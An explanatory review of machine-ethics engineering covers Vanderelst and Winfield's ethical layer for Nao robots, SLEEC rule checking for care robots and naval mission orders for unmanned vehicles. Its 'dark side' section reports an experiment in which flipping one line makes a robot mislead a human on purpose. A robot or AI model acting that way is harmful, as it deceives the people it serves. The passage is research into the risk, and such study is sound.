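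4. It scored where each of them would end up.

The score, q, depends on the distance d in metres from the dangerous place:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives a score of about 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away and 0.92 at half a metre. The layer counts the human as safe if their score is above 0.75, which means they are more than about 36 centimetres away.

To represent Asimov's laws, the layer adds the robot's score to the human's only when the human is safe and has given no order, and otherwise uses the human's score alone. The robot therefore protects itself only when doing so neither endangers the human nor disobeys an order. The layer sends the robot to the best option if that option scores more than 0.2 above the worst. Otherwise, it does not interfere with the controller.

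Vanderelst and Winfield used the same code in all four experiments. In each one, the robot's initial destination was B.

| What the experiment tested | Dangerous place | Human | Order to the robot | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | B | Stood still | None | Went to A instead |
| Obedience | B | Stood still | Go to B | Went to B |
| Human safety | A | Walked towards A | None | Blocked the human, then went to B |
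| Human safety and obedience | A | Walked towards A | Go to B | Blocked the human, then went to B |

In the obedience experiment, the robot walked into danger because the layer did not intervene. The order removed the robot's own score from the calculation, and the human was equally safe whatever the robot did, so every option scored the same and the controller carried out the order. In the human-safety experiment, the robot went closer to the danger than the human did to block the way before heading for B. Vanderelst and Winfield also ran a version of the last experiment with A safe and B dangerous, and the robot went directly to B as ordered. The robot interrupted an order only when the human needed protection.

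The results show that the layer can put three priorities in the right order on a physical robot. The problem was much easier than protecting a real person, though. The experimenters told the layer which place was dangerous, and the "human" always stopped when the robot got in its way, whereas a real person might step around a knee-high robot.

Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and sent the two humans to different dangerous places. They thought a reasonable robot would first save whoever was closer to danger and then try to save the other. Their robot instead went to the slower human, who was farther from danger. The layer added the two humans' scores and chose the best single action, so it could not plan one rescue after another. The researchers had not foreseen this behaviour and said people could regard it as unethical.

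They thought verification could detect such problems. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* had already applied model checking to a version of the consequence engine.

### The dark side of ethical robots

A robot that can work out how to protect someone can use the same predictions to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two Nao robots, one of which stood in for a human. They used a simplified shell game, in which a player guesses where a ball is hidden. Two places on the floor were answer buttons, one right and one wrong. The experimenters told the robot which was right, but the "human" had to guess.

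The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either one. Its simulator assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed. The scoring formula was the same as before, except that d was now the distance from the wrong button. One line of code determined whose result counted:

- The *ethical* robot maximised the human's score. It waved its arms to point out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere.
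- The *competitive* robot maximised its own score. It went to the right button itself, whatever the human was doing.
- The *aggressive* robot maximised the negative of the human's score. It pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one, and did nothing if the human was already making a mistake.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. The better a robot understands what people want and how they will react, the more an unscrupulous manufacturer or hacker could exploit that understanding.

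One reply is that anyone who can rewrite a robot's code can make it harmful, with or without an ethical layer. Many robots also need to predict human behaviour for ordinary reasons, such as a delivery robot anticipating where pedestrians will walk. Leaving out ethical control would therefore remove only some of the dangerous abilities. But the objection is stronger for a care robot that needs a detailed model of a patient's fears and preferences to treat them well, because a simpler robot might not have that model.

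The risk also depends on what the ethical component can do. Disabling a component that could only veto actions would restore the original robot, without adding any harmful behaviour. The ethical layer can start actions, so reversing its score produced a robot that actively misled people. Arkin's governor also does more than veto, because it chooses weapons and release positions. Reversing the comparison in that search would make it favour the most harmful attack instead of the least harmful.

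Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring robots to authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this technical defence was feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker, and they called for regulation and legislation.

Winfield later became more pessimistic. In Winfield, in *Ethical robots*, the benefits of building such robots "far outweigh any ethical hazards".

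By 2018, when Robohub published *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield had serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues are more favourable in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. They see good initial reasons to pursue ethical machines, including the chance to improve people's ethical behaviour, and want researchers to clarify and manage the risks.

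The shell game shows that the change takes little work for someone with access to the code, but not how likely anyone is to get that access, which depends on the robot's security and on who controls its software.

### How much is tied to one robot?

The overall design of these systems was meant to extend beyond one architecture. Arkin intended the governor to be general, and Vanderelst and Winfield kept the ethical layer separate so that engineers could standardise it across robots and controllers. They also wanted to be able to swap in different ethical rules for different users or circumstances.

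Vanderelst and Winfield did not show the same ethical layer working with a second, independently built controller. Even on the same type of robot, they changed several parts of the layer when they moved from the dangerous-place experiments to the shell game. They kept the cycle of generating, predicting and scoring, and even the numbers in the scoring formula. But they replaced the list of actions, added an assumption about how people respond to pointing, and changed what the distance in the formula measured.

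Suppose that a hospital wanted to use the layer on a wheeled robot, or wanted the Nao to protect a patient's privacy by closing a door. Engineers would have to make roughly these changes:

| Part of the layer | Wheeled robot, same safety norm | Same Nao, new privacy norm |
|---|---|---|
| Generating actions | List the new robot's possible movements | Add actions such as closing the door and asking permission |
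| Predicting outcomes | Model the new robot's motion and controller | Model who could see the patient and how the patient might respond |
| Scoring outcomes | Keep the distance score if it suits the danger | Score privacy and decide how to weigh it against safety |
| Overriding the controller | Connect the layer to the new controller | Add commands for the new actions |

Either robot would also need another way to locate people, since patients would not wear helmets with reflective beads.

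Some norms fit the layer more easily than others. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that it could handle the Andersons' medication reminder by repeating the reminder while the predicted benefit of the medicine, or the harm of missing it, is above a threshold. A health worker or a database would supply the predictions. Consent is harder to express this way, because a patient's refusal may matter even when overriding it would lead to a better outcome. Winfield acknowledges in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty than one that judges consequences.

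Arkin's governor can represent duties directly, and its individual rules are easier to move to another robot. A rule against attacks near cultural landmarks can keep its formula on a new drone, as long as engineers connect the term "near cultural landmark" to that drone's sensors and maps. Adding a prohibition is also fairly simple if the robot can already detect the relevant facts. Shim and Arkin had to change more because their robot needed to act as well as refrain from acting. They wrote new rules, detectors and responses, then had to revise them after the expert's review.

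Vanderelst and Winfield did not change the ethical layer for the two-person trial, because their software could already handle more than one human. The robot went to the wrong person first, which shows that code can behave differently in a new situation even when it needs no rewriting.

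## How can rules with exceptions be written and checked for contradictions?

After a group has agreed on its rules in plain language, someone has to write them in a formal language so that software can search them for contradictions. Yaman and colleagues designed the SLEEC language for this. It reads almost like English, so lawyers and doctors can check the formal version themselves.

### The SLEEC language

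A SLEEC file starts with definitions of what the robot can sense and do. *Events*, such as a smoke alarm going off or the robot calling for help, happen at one instant. *Measures* are values the robot can look up at any time. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a level on an ordered scale, such as light, moderate or strong wind.

The rules come next, in this form:

when *trigger* and *guard* then *response* within *deadline* unless *condition* then *other response*

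The trigger is an event, and the guard is an optional condition on the measures. The response is an event that must happen before the deadline. If "not" precedes the response, the event must not happen during that time. A prohibition always needs a time limit, because without one it would disable the action permanently. The rest of the rule is the defeater.

A rule can also specify what to do after a missed deadline. In Yaman and colleagues' main example, a firefighting drone that starts its camera near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds; "otherwise" it must fly home.

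Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the ALMI cooking robot:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied, then RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | No defeater |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents, then no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

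R3 protects the autonomy of someone who has fallen but does not want help. The robot checks humanAssents at the moment it finds the person on the floor. If the person does not agree to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes.

A defeater can also cancel the robot's duty without specifying another response. Suppose a rule requires the robot to open the curtains on request "unless underDressed". If the user is undressed, the rule no longer applies, so the robot can open the curtains without breaking it.

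*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* defends this interpretation with the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." This suggests that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but does not strictly mean it, since she might join remotely. A rule writer who wants the curtains to stay closed therefore has to add "then not OpenCurtain" and a time limit to the rule.

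### What several "unless" clauses mean together

Researchers disagree about how to read a rule with more than one defeater. Suppose a rule has a trigger C₀ and a normal response O₀, followed by "unless C₁ then O₁" and "unless C₂ then O₂".

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* uses a *nested* reading, in which each clause is an exception to the clause before it. C₂ therefore matters only if C₁ is true. If C₁ is false, the robot gives its normal response whatever the value of C₂:

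C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀

For Yaman and colleagues, the last clause whose condition is true wins, even if all the earlier conditions are false:

C₀ ∧ C₂ → O₂

Calinescu and colleagues also give precedence to the last clause whose condition is true. According to a footnote in the paper that uses the nested reading, the brackets could be placed the other way.

The two readings differ only when a later condition is true and an earlier one is false. The difference doesn't show in the curtain rule, which most of these papers use as an example. If the user is dressed but highly distressed, the nested reading gives the normal response and the other reading gives the response to distress, but both responses are to open the curtains.

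The difference matters in a rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for their rehabilitation robot. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits for a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three defeaters:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
2. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like to do.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

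Suppose that a patient completes every repetition but hurts a shoulder on the last one. In the nested reading, the first condition is false, so the robot ignores the injury and shows the next exercise. If the last true clause wins, it calls the nurse. The readings differ in other cases too:

| Patient | Nested reading | Last true clause wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt, finished every repetition | Show the next exercise | Alert the nurse |
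| Hurt, stopped early, not yet encouraged | Encourage the patient | Alert the nurse |
| Hurt, stopped early, already encouraged | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |
| Unhurt, finished after encouragement | Show the next exercise | Ask how the patient is |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the nested reading so that the robot would look for an injury only after trying encouragement, to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They leave severe problems to other parts of the robot's software. But the result in the second row is hard to defend, because the robot urges an injured patient to continue. The alternative reading has a smaller fault in the last row, where the robot questions a patient who has just done what it asked.

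The SLEEC language has curly brackets for grouping clauses, and with them a writer can get a sensible answer in all four cases. In simplified form, the rule would be:

```
when ExerciseStopped then ShowNextExercise
  unless tooFewRepetitions then
    { Encourage unless alreadyEncouraged then AskPatient }
  unless hurt then AlertNurse
```

Here the question about encouragement arises only for patients who stopped early, while the robot always calls the nurse after an injury. Assadi and Inverardi avoid the problem by replacing "unless" with a chain of "if" and "else if". The robot then acts on the first true condition, so the writer must put the most important condition first. Whichever notation a team chooses, the people who approve a rule should see a table like the one above, because they cannot tell from the English sentence which reading the robot will use.

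### Four kinds of fault

Even if every rule has a clear meaning, the rules may not work together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines four faults in terms of *traces*, which are possible histories of what happens and when. Adding a rule can only reduce the set of traces that the rules allow.

Two or more rules conflict if the robot can reach a situation where it cannot obey them all. Some conflicts occur every time a rule applies. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after it. Others, called *situational conflicts*, occur only in particular circumstances, so people reading the rules can easily miss them.

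A rule is **redundant** if removing it would not allow any new traces. Suppose one rule requires an immediate signal after a request for open curtains, and a second requires the curtains to be open within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that requires open curtains within 30 minutes of the request is then redundant, but it would not be if the second rule allowed 40 minutes. Redundant rules do no harm at first, but a team that later changes one rule and forgets the other may create a conflict.

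Rules are **insufficient** if the robot can obey all of them and still do something people want to prevent, which Feng and colleagues call a *concern*. For example, the curtain rule that merely stops applying when the user is undressed is insufficient to protect privacy.

Rules are over-restrictive if they make it impossible for the robot to do something it was designed to do. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can never stay with the user for half an hour afterwards.

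Software can find conflicts and redundancy from the rules alone. To find the other two faults, it also needs a list of concerns and purposes, which people have to write.

### Checking rules in pairs

Yaman and colleagues check rules with *tock-CSP*, a notation that describes a system as a set of processes that carry out events. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time, such as a second. Their software turns each rule into a process that waits for its trigger and then allows only behaviour that satisfies the required response.

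To compare two rules, the SLEEC-TK toolkit runs their processes side by side. An event that both rules mention can happen only when both processes allow it, and both processes use the same values for the measures. The toolkit then uses a model checker called FDR to search for a point at which nothing more can happen, or at which time passes but the robot can do nothing. Either result means the rules conflict.

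One of the drone's rules requires it to start flying home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cooler than 25 °C. Another forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, because a loud drone should not approach the people at its base. FDR found that these rules conflict if the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds later. The first rule then requires the drone to start flying home within the next 47 seconds, while the second still forbids it.

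This method needs to compare only rules that mention the same event. The largest set in Feng and colleagues' study has 39 rules, which make at most 741 pairs. Yaman and colleagues expect most robots to have tens of rules rather than hundreds, so they think the checking will remain manageable. But checking pairs cannot find a fault that involves three rules. For example, the 30-minute curtain rule is redundant only when both of the others are present.

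### Checking the whole set

Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules together. It translates them into a form of first-order logic, which can make statements about all events of a kind, such as "every request has a response within 30 minutes". A program called a satisfiability solver then looks for a trace that fits a given description:

| Fault | What the solver looks for | The rules have the fault if |
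|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | A trace that triggers the rule and obeys every rule | It finds none |
| Redundancy | A trace that breaks this rule and obeys all the others | It finds none |
| Over-restrictiveness | A trace that achieves the purpose and obeys every rule | It finds none |
| Insufficiency | A trace that contains the concern and obeys every rule | It finds one |

Finding situational conflicts takes a more complicated search. The solver looks for a history in which the robot has broken no rule so far, but a rule now requires a response that other rules block. This search misses some situational conflicts in which no response is blocked, so the rules may still conflict even if it finds nothing.

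When the solver finds a trace, the tool shows it to the user as an example. When no trace exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the words in the rules that cause the problem.

The two methods can give different answers for the same rules. Yaman and colleagues describe two drone rules that both apply when the battery is critical. With a person nearby and a temperature of 33 °C, one requires the drone to go home and the other to sound its alarm. Their method reports a conflict because, in tock-CSP, each rule also blocks the action that the other requires. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, a robot satisfies a response by carrying it out in time, whatever else it does, so the drone could obey both rules by flying home with its alarm sounding. A team needs to know which meaning its tool uses to interpret the result.

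### When a fall and a fire coincide

Calinescu and colleagues used the pairwise method to find a situational conflict in the ALMI rules between R2, about fire, and R3, about falls. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to show how the whole-set tool reports a conflict.

Suppose that the person falls and refuses help, and that the smoke alarm goes off a minute later:

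| Minute | What happens | R2 (fire) | R3 (fall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person falls and refuses a call | Does not apply | No call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call by minute 3 | No call until minute 4 |
| 3 | The time for the fire call runs out | Call now | No call until minute 4 |

At minute 3 the robot has to break one of the rules, as it does whenever the alarm goes off less than two minutes after the fall. If the alarm goes off at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling between minutes 4 and 5, but it has to wait at least a minute before calling, while the kitchen may be on fire.

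These times use the four-minute ban in Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules. Their discussion of the conflict mentions a three-minute ban instead. With that shorter ban, the rules would conflict only if the alarm went off less than a minute after the fall.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first, because the ban ends at minute 1 and the fire call is never due before minute 2. The robot therefore always has time to make the call without breaking the ban.

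But it does not always work if the alarm comes first. R2 gives the robot two minutes to call, and the person may fall during that time. Suppose that the alarm goes off at minute 0 and the robot has not yet called when the person falls:

| Time of the fall | Fire call due by | One-minute ban ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 1 minute 30 seconds | The robot has 30 seconds in which to call |
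| 90 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes 30 seconds | Conflict |

The shorter ban therefore makes the conflict rarer but does not remove it. A robot that called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid the conflict, but R2 allows it to wait. Yaman and colleagues' definition of a conflict covers every sequence of events that the two rules permit, so the repaired rules still count as conflicting.

A more reliable repair would add a defeater to R3 that lifts the ban if the smoke alarm is already sounding when the person falls. This defeater and the one-minute ban would together cover both orders of events. Another option is to define separate events for calling medical help and calling the fire service. Someone who refuses help with a fall has not refused the fire service, and the rules conflict only because they use one event for both calls. Yaman and colleagues suggest a similar split for a dressing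 robot that contacts its support team for different reasons.

Calinescu and colleagues also describe how the finished robot would apply the rules, and in that description the smoke alarm takes priority over the ban. This would resolve the conflict in either order. However, the revised rules omit this priority, so a checking tool or a person reading the rules would miss it.

### When the person cannot answer

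R3 also treats an unconscious person as refusing help, so for four minutes the robot must not call for help. Calinescu and colleagues report this as over-restrictive because the robot is supposed to get help for someone who has collapsed.

The rules are also insufficient in this case, because once the ban ends they allow the robot to call but don't require it to. The robot could leave an unconscious person on the floor indefinitely without breaking R3.

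The solver cannot find either fault unless someone describes the case in the terms the rules use. The rules do not link unconsciousness to assent, so a person has to realise that someone who cannot speak also counts as "not humanAssents", and then write a purpose such as "the robot can call within four minutes for a fallen person who has not assented". The solver can then prove that R3 makes this impossible.

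The repair adds a new measure, userResponsive. In the revised rule, R3', the ban applies only if the person does not assent and is responsive, and it lasts for one minute:

| State of the person | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Awake and refuses | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Unresponsive | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

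The robot needs a new capability to apply R3'. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to detect a response. The robot might classify a deaf person who does not hear the question as unresponsive and call for help that they may not want. This is probably a better mistake than failing to call for help when someone needs it.

R3' still has a gap. The robot looks up the measures when it finds the person on the floor. If the person refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, no new event triggers the rule, and the robot never has to call. The team could close it by adding an event for a person who stops responding and a rule that requires a call when that happens. They would then need to check the new rule against all the others.

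### How well the checks work

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a dressing robot, a forest-protection system and software that monitors drivers' attention. Eight people (an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers) wrote 233 rules for these systems and reviewed them by hand before using the tool.

The tool took between about 20 and 50 seconds to check each system on a laptop. Its detailed results list 68 genuine faults:

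| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Insufficiency | 38 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |

The total is uncertain, because the same paper's summary lists 62 faults, and Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 for the same number of rules. By any of these counts, a careful manual review had missed dozens of faults. The situational conflicts would have been especially hard to find by reading, since each depended on particular values of two or three of at least 20 measures.

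The checks for insufficiency also raised six false alarms, which the rule writers traced to overly broad wording in their concerns. Some cases led to long discussions. For example, the tool could show that the rules for a health-monitoring system let patients disconnect their own sensors, but the rule writers had to decide whether this was a fault.

Of the changes made to repair the rule sets, about 60 percent added a rule, 23 percent refined one, 10 percent deleted one and 7 percent merged rules. A system that helps autonomous cars give way to emergency vehicles started with 19 rules, and its team added 20 more to fix 11 faults. Each new rule can conflict with the existing ones, so a team should run the checks again after every repair.

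The rule writers estimated that using the tool instead of their manual review would have saved them at least 10 hours. However, the study had no control group, and the rule writers co-wrote the paper, although they worked separately from the people who built the tool.

There is less evidence about the pairwise method. Yaman and colleagues applied it to the drone and to a dressing robot with four expert-written rules. Only two of the dressing robot's rules shared an event, so there was one pair to check, and it had no faults. Yaman and colleagues do not report how long the checks took.

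*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* proves that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can grow very steeply as the set gets larger. The times Feng and colleagues report suggest that this is not yet a practical problem for sets of up to 39 rules.

### Explaining faults to the people who wrote the rules

Users of the first version of LEGOS-SLEEC complained that its fault reports listed every measure at every moment, even when it was irrelevant. They also had to guess where they had made typing errors. Kolyakov and colleagues added error messages and automatic completion, and removed the irrelevant measures from the reports.

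A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer then resolved faults with both versions. All four were faster with the new one, taking 23 to 60 percent less time to resolve conflicts and 27 to 62 percent less to resolve insufficiencies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only four participants and each used the two versions on different systems.

For each concern, the new version also lists existing rules that mention the same events, to help users decide whether to change a rule or write a new one. The list was useful when it was short, but with more than four rules it was not much better than reading the whole set.

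Researchers have also started to use language models for this work. Kolyakov and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, for a method that builds the checks into writing and validating rules. Calinescu and colleagues combine SLEEC-TK with a 2025 tool by Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu that uses a language model to help people understand and resolve the faults the model checker finds. They give no figures for how well it works.

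Language models seem well suited to explaining the conflicts that a model checker finds. The checker reports the conflict between the fire and fall rules as a string of event names and tocks, which a language model could turn into a short story about a person who falls just before a fire. Language models also seem well suited to suggesting background knowledge that the rule writers took for granted, such as the fact that an unconscious person cannot assent.

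A language model's explanation may be fluent but describe the wrong cause, and false background knowledge could make the solver miss a real fault. It is safest for the language model to make suggestions and for the formal tool to check them, and repairs need the same check. The one-minute ban looks like a sensible fix for the ALMI rules, but seeing that it is incomplete requires checking both orders of events.

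### Conditions that are partly true

The checking tools treat a condition such as "highly distressed" as either true or false, but distress comes in degrees. The SLEEC language can approximate these degrees with an ordered scale. In Yaman and colleagues' version of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains if the user's distress is above "medium".

Assadi and Inverardi's fuzzy method turns the person's age and three vital signs into a finer distress score:

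1. It works out how well each measurement fits each of three categories, such as low, medium and high, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It applies a list of rules such as "if the person is old and all three other measurements are high, distress is high". There are 81 combinations of categories, and someone has to choose a distress level for each.
3. It gives each rule a weight, w, equal to the fit of its worst-fitting measurement.
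4. It takes a weighted average of the rules' distress levels, D, where low counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8.

The final score is:

distress = Σ(D × w) / Σw

When an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them if the score is above 0.6. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the score is 0.635, so the robot opens them.

They chose 0.6 because they consider higher scores to be mainly in the "high" range. Their formula does not quite support this. If only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means that the medium rules have 55 percent of the weight and the high rules have 45 percent:

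0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635

The score exceeds 0.6 once the high rules have more than a third of the weight. Requiring them to have more than half would mean raising the threshold to 0.65, and the curtains in the example would then stay closed.

Choosing between a distress threshold of 0.6 and one of 0.65 is an ethical decision, because the threshold determines how upset someone must be before their distress outweighs their privacy. A checking tool could treat "distress above 0.6" as an ordinary condition and look for conflicts with other rules. But if no other rule used the distress score, the tool would find the same conflicts at 0.65, so the people who write the rule have to choose the number themselves.

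## How can constraints be written into the mission orders that a person approves?

The cooking robot's rules about falls and fires apply whatever the robot is doing. Another approach is to attach constraints to a single mission and have a person approve the whole plan before the robot sets off. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School developed this approach for unmanned underwater and surface vehicles, which may be out of contact with their operators for much of a mission.

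### Orders instead of moral reasoning

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, complain that earlier approaches either relied on highly abstract artificial intelligence or were "hard wired" into one robot's architecture, so nobody else could repeat them. They say Arkin's plan for a robot with a form of guilt depends on AI that nobody had developed.

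Their alternative is to treat a robot as a navy treats a crew. Sailors decide whether they may fire on a ship by following orders that already include legal limits and rules of engagement, not by reasoning from first principles. The school's researchers think a robot can follow such orders without any moral reasoning if people write them precisely enough.

Navies also hold a commander responsible for what subordinates do, even when they are out of contact. This is fair only if the commander has reason to trust them, so they must be qualified for the task, confirm that they understand the order, and be able to tell how the task is going and when it is finished. The researchers require the same of a robot, and they hold the people who build and deploy it responsible for what it does.

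This is partly a reply to critics such as the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argue that nobody could be held accountable for harm done by a fully autonomous weapon. In the naval method, a named person has approved every step of the plan. But the researchers say both that liability depends on being able to foresee the outcome and that whoever deploys a potentially lethal vehicle is liable for what it does, even if nobody foresaw it. An operator whose vehicle hit a boat because of a hidden sonar fault would be excused under the first standard and blamed under the second.

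The comparison with a crew is weakest when the orders don't cover a situation. A sailor can ask for guidance, use common sense or refuse an unlawful order. The researchers accept that a robot can't be relied on to do these things, so its orders must specify in advance what it does whenever a task goes wrong. Whoever writes the orders therefore has to make the moral judgement.

Constraints are easier to write into orders for missions at sea than for missions elsewhere. Brutzman and colleagues point out that there are few civilians underwater and that nautical charts show most structures on the seabed. In their example, a vehicle is following an enemy submarine when the submarine illegally enters a marine reserve. The vehicle either abandons the mission or refers the decision to its commander. A robot in a busy kitchen would meet many more situations that its orders did not cover.

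### Three requirements for mission orders

The researchers set three requirements that orders must meet before a person can reasonably take responsibility for them:

- *Semantic correctness*: the operator fully understands the mission and can establish that it will move from one task to the next as intended, in all foreseeable circumstances.
- *Consistent clarity*: the vehicle carries out the same description that the operator approved, and nothing can change its meaning in between.
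- *Executable composition*: the orders consist entirely of basic behaviours that people trust this particular vehicle to perform. The vehicle must also recognise when it cannot complete a task and when it is about to break a constraint.

The orders run on a control architecture called the *Rational Behavior Model*, which dates from 1993 and copies the chain of command on a submarine. The *strategic* level corresponds to the commanding officer, the *tactical* level to the officers on watch, and the *execution* level to the crew who work the rudders and engines.

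The strategic level holds little besides the mission orders, with no map, clock or sensor readings. It sends the tactical level a goal, then waits for a reply. The tactical level steers the vehicle, keeps a model of its surroundings and checks whether the vehicle may be about to break a constraint.

### The search-and-sample mission

The researchers' standard example has five goals. Each one ends in success, failure or an imminent constraint violation, and the orders specify what comes next in each case:

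| Goal | Success | Failure | Imminent violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Take a sample from Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The last-column entries for goals 2 and 3 are assumptions, to make the example complete.

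Some constraints cover the whole mission and others only part of it:

| Constraint | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Navigation is accurate to within acceptable limits | Whole mission |
| All safety equipment works | Whole mission |
| The vehicle can detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres | Whole mission |
| All mission systems work | Goals 1 to 3 |
| The vehicle stays 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes, or at least 20 metres deep | Goals 1 to 4 |

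A further constraint requires the vehicle to keep at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects.

Most of these are closer to safety limits than to ethical constraints, but the researchers call them ethical because a vehicle that violated them could kill someone. The researchers also require every constraint to evaluate to true or false, so "within acceptable limits" needs a figure.

### The Mission Execution Automaton

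The researchers define the strategic level mathematically as a *Mission Execution Automaton*, M:

M = (Q, Γi, Γr, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The possible states of the mission | The five goals, "complete" and "aborted" |
| Γi | Commands to the tactical level | "Search Area A" and so on |
| Γr | Replies from the tactical level | Success, failure, constraint |
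| b | A blank command, which gets no reply, so the automaton stops | Nothing left to do |
| δ | A function that takes the current state and the reply and gives the next state | δ(Goal 1, constraint) = Goal 4 |
| γ | A function that gives the command for each state | γ(Goal 1) = "Search Area A" |
| q₀ | The starting state | Goal 1 |
| F | The final states | "Complete" and "aborted" |

The function δ contains the decisions that a person approves. Its formal type is:

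δ: (Q \ F) × Γr → Q

Here Q \ F means every state except the final ones. With five goals and three replies, δ has 15 entries, one for each cell in the table of goals. The researchers add a set C of constraints and a function τ (tau) that assigns some of them to each state. For example, τ(Goal 5) includes the three constraints that cover the whole mission.

The automaton is a variant of the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The researchers replaced the tape with any outside agent that can receive commands and reply. The strategic level works the same way whether the agent is a vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so a person can rehearse the mission by playing the part of the vehicle. The program that runs any such mission is 14 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and the orders for this mission are another 28.

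Because the mission has no loops, a person can try every possible run. There are 18 runs if the only outcomes are success and failure, and 57 with all three outcomes in the table above. Trying them all takes a few hours, but the number of runs grows quickly as goals are added, so the researchers want missions to stay small enough for a person to test.

Testing every run is useful only if someone knows what should happen in each. An unintended mismatch in the 2013 paper illustrates this. The written orders send the vehicle to Goal 4, the meeting with the other vehicle, if it cannot search Area A ethically. In the test log, a person reports this problem, but the software orders a search of Area B.

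The tactical level is harder to test. Searching an area full of obstacles, for example, involves moving forward, checking and backtracking many times, and nobody can test the search on every possible seabed. The researchers therefore set a time limit. If the search takes too long, the tactical level reports failure and the mission continues along a branch that a person has already approved. Because of this safeguard, they would even accept experimental AI at this level. But it protects only against failures that the vehicle reports. If the search software misses an object and reports that the area is clear, the strategic level will continue the mission as if the area were clear.

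### A run in which constraints stop every goal

In one of the researchers' test runs, the person playing the vehicle answers "constraint" every time:

1. The strategic level orders a search of Area A. The reply is "constraint", so it moves to Goal 4.
2. It orders the meeting in Area C. The reply is "constraint", so it moves to Goal 5.
3. It orders a return to base. The reply is "constraint", so it aborts the mission.

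A single fault could keep the vehicle from ever attempting goals 2 and 3. Suppose its sonar deteriorates during the first search, so that it can no longer detect ships 5,000 metres away. The constraint requiring that detection range covers the whole mission, including the journey home, so the vehicle isn't allowed to go home either.

Someone then has to decide what "abort" means for a vehicle at sea. If it surfaces, it could be in the path of a ship it cannot detect, and if it stops its engines, it could drift into a shipping lane. A planner who saw this outcome in rehearsal might relax the constraint for Goal 5 or order the vehicle to return at a safe depth. Finding such problems before launch is probably the method's greatest practical benefit.

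### Why a violation needs its own branch

In the 2013 version of the method, a constraint violation counted as a failure of the task. The vehicle with the faulty sonar would follow the failure branch from Goal 1 to Goal 3 and try to search Area B. Searching Area B makes sense if the vehicle found nothing in Area A, but not if it can no longer detect ships. With a third branch, the planner can send the vehicle straight to the other vehicle.

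The third branch also lets an investigator see from the mission log whether the vehicle was unable to do something or not permitted to do it, and it prompts planners to think about violations separately for every goal. Brutzman and colleagues had already suggested the third branch as a possible improvement in 2013. Planners could express the same things in a larger diagram with only two branches, but that diagram would be harder for a commander to check.

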